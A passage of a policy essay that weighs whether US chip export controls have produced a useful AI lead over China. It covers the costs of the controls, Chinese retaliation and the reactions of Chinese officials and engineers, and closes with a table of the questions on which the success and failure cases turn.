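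Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

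If American companies agreed to such a limit, the lag would determine how long the agreement could leave China out, because Chinese companies would reach the same level some months later and nothing would oblige them to stop there. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing AI development through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

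### What the controls cost

It makes sense to weigh the costs of the controls against the two to five months they have probably added to the lag, not against the whole lag. If the lag would have been two to five months without them, the earlier table implies that between 34 and 65 percent of fast-moving defenders would have finished in time, compared with 77 percent with a seven-month lag. The controls also reduce the number of copies China can run, a benefit the lag doesn't measure.

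Lost sales to China have so far cost less than they appear to, because Nvidia could sell most of the chips to other buyers. If demand elsewhere fell, losing the Chinese market would cost much more.

In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers use in chips and weapons. China could retaliate more dangerously if the controls worked too well. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression.

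Both could be right at different times. A country that expects to fall further behind every year has a special reason to act this year, which it would lack if it expected to stay seven months behind. That is an argument for preferring a small, steady lag to the growing lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

A stronger Chinese chip industry is the drawback that depends most on timing. Ding, like Ben Thompson, thinks it would matter most if AI takes ten years or more to have a major effect.

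Trust is harder to measure. Amodei wants to widen the lead over China and also coordinate with it on safety, and Chinese commentators have noticed the tension. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation while openly trying to slow China down.

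The reaction of Chinese engineers is more worrying for anyone who hopes for an agreement than the predictable reaction of officials and state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters in Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him. Zhang thinks the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are coming to believe that simple hostility to China motivates those researchers. These Chinese people would have to persuade their own government that American warnings about AI are sincere.

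Ding also thinks stricter chip controls could make future agreements harder to check. Governments might one day use features built into chips to verify that a country is keeping an agreement, and stricter controls would make China less willing to cooperate. If China ran its AI on Huawei's chips, America could not carry out these checks through Nvidia.

But the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. Amodei notes that the White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both sides to discuss the pace of AI development at talks that month, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US delegation. Anthropic argues that such talks go best when America is far ahead. Beijing might also sign a limit on AI more readily if it were behind, since the limit would then restrict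 the US first. Nobody has tested either idea, because the talks have not yet got as far as binding limits.

### The best case on each side

The case for calling the lag a success is that America has kept the lead in every broad public measure, and Chinese companies have had to choose between training models and serving customers. Defenders also got the most dangerous hacking tool months before China had anything similar. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, even a seven-month lead could matter a great deal, and China's chip industry will mature too late to change the result. A small lead also gives Beijing less reason to panic than a large one would.

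Someone could call the lag a failure because it is closer to the bad one of Anthropic's own two scenarios, and China would have had part of it even without the restrictions. On this view, open-weight releases soon give everyone the dangerous abilities, and the lead is too short for the year or two of extra safety work that Amodei wants. The restrictions have also strengthened Huawei and made an agreement with China harder to reach.

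The two cases disagree less about the size of the lag than about these facts:

| Question | A success if | A failure if |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI have its largest effects? | Within a few years | After ten years or more |
| How much of the lag did the controls add? | About five months | Two months or less |
| How quickly can defenders use a head start? | Within months | Only after a year or more |
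| Does power come from many copies or from one? | Many | One is enough |
| Will Chinese companies keep releasing their best models? | No | Yes |
| How much extra time does safety work need? | Weeks or months | Years |

A small, steady lag could count as a success by one measure and a failure by another. Early and rapid AI progress would make the controls look better on cost, because China would have no time to build enough chips of its own. But it would also leave the least time for safety work, and a company that believed its lead was about to become decisive would find it hardest to give up any of that lead by waiting.
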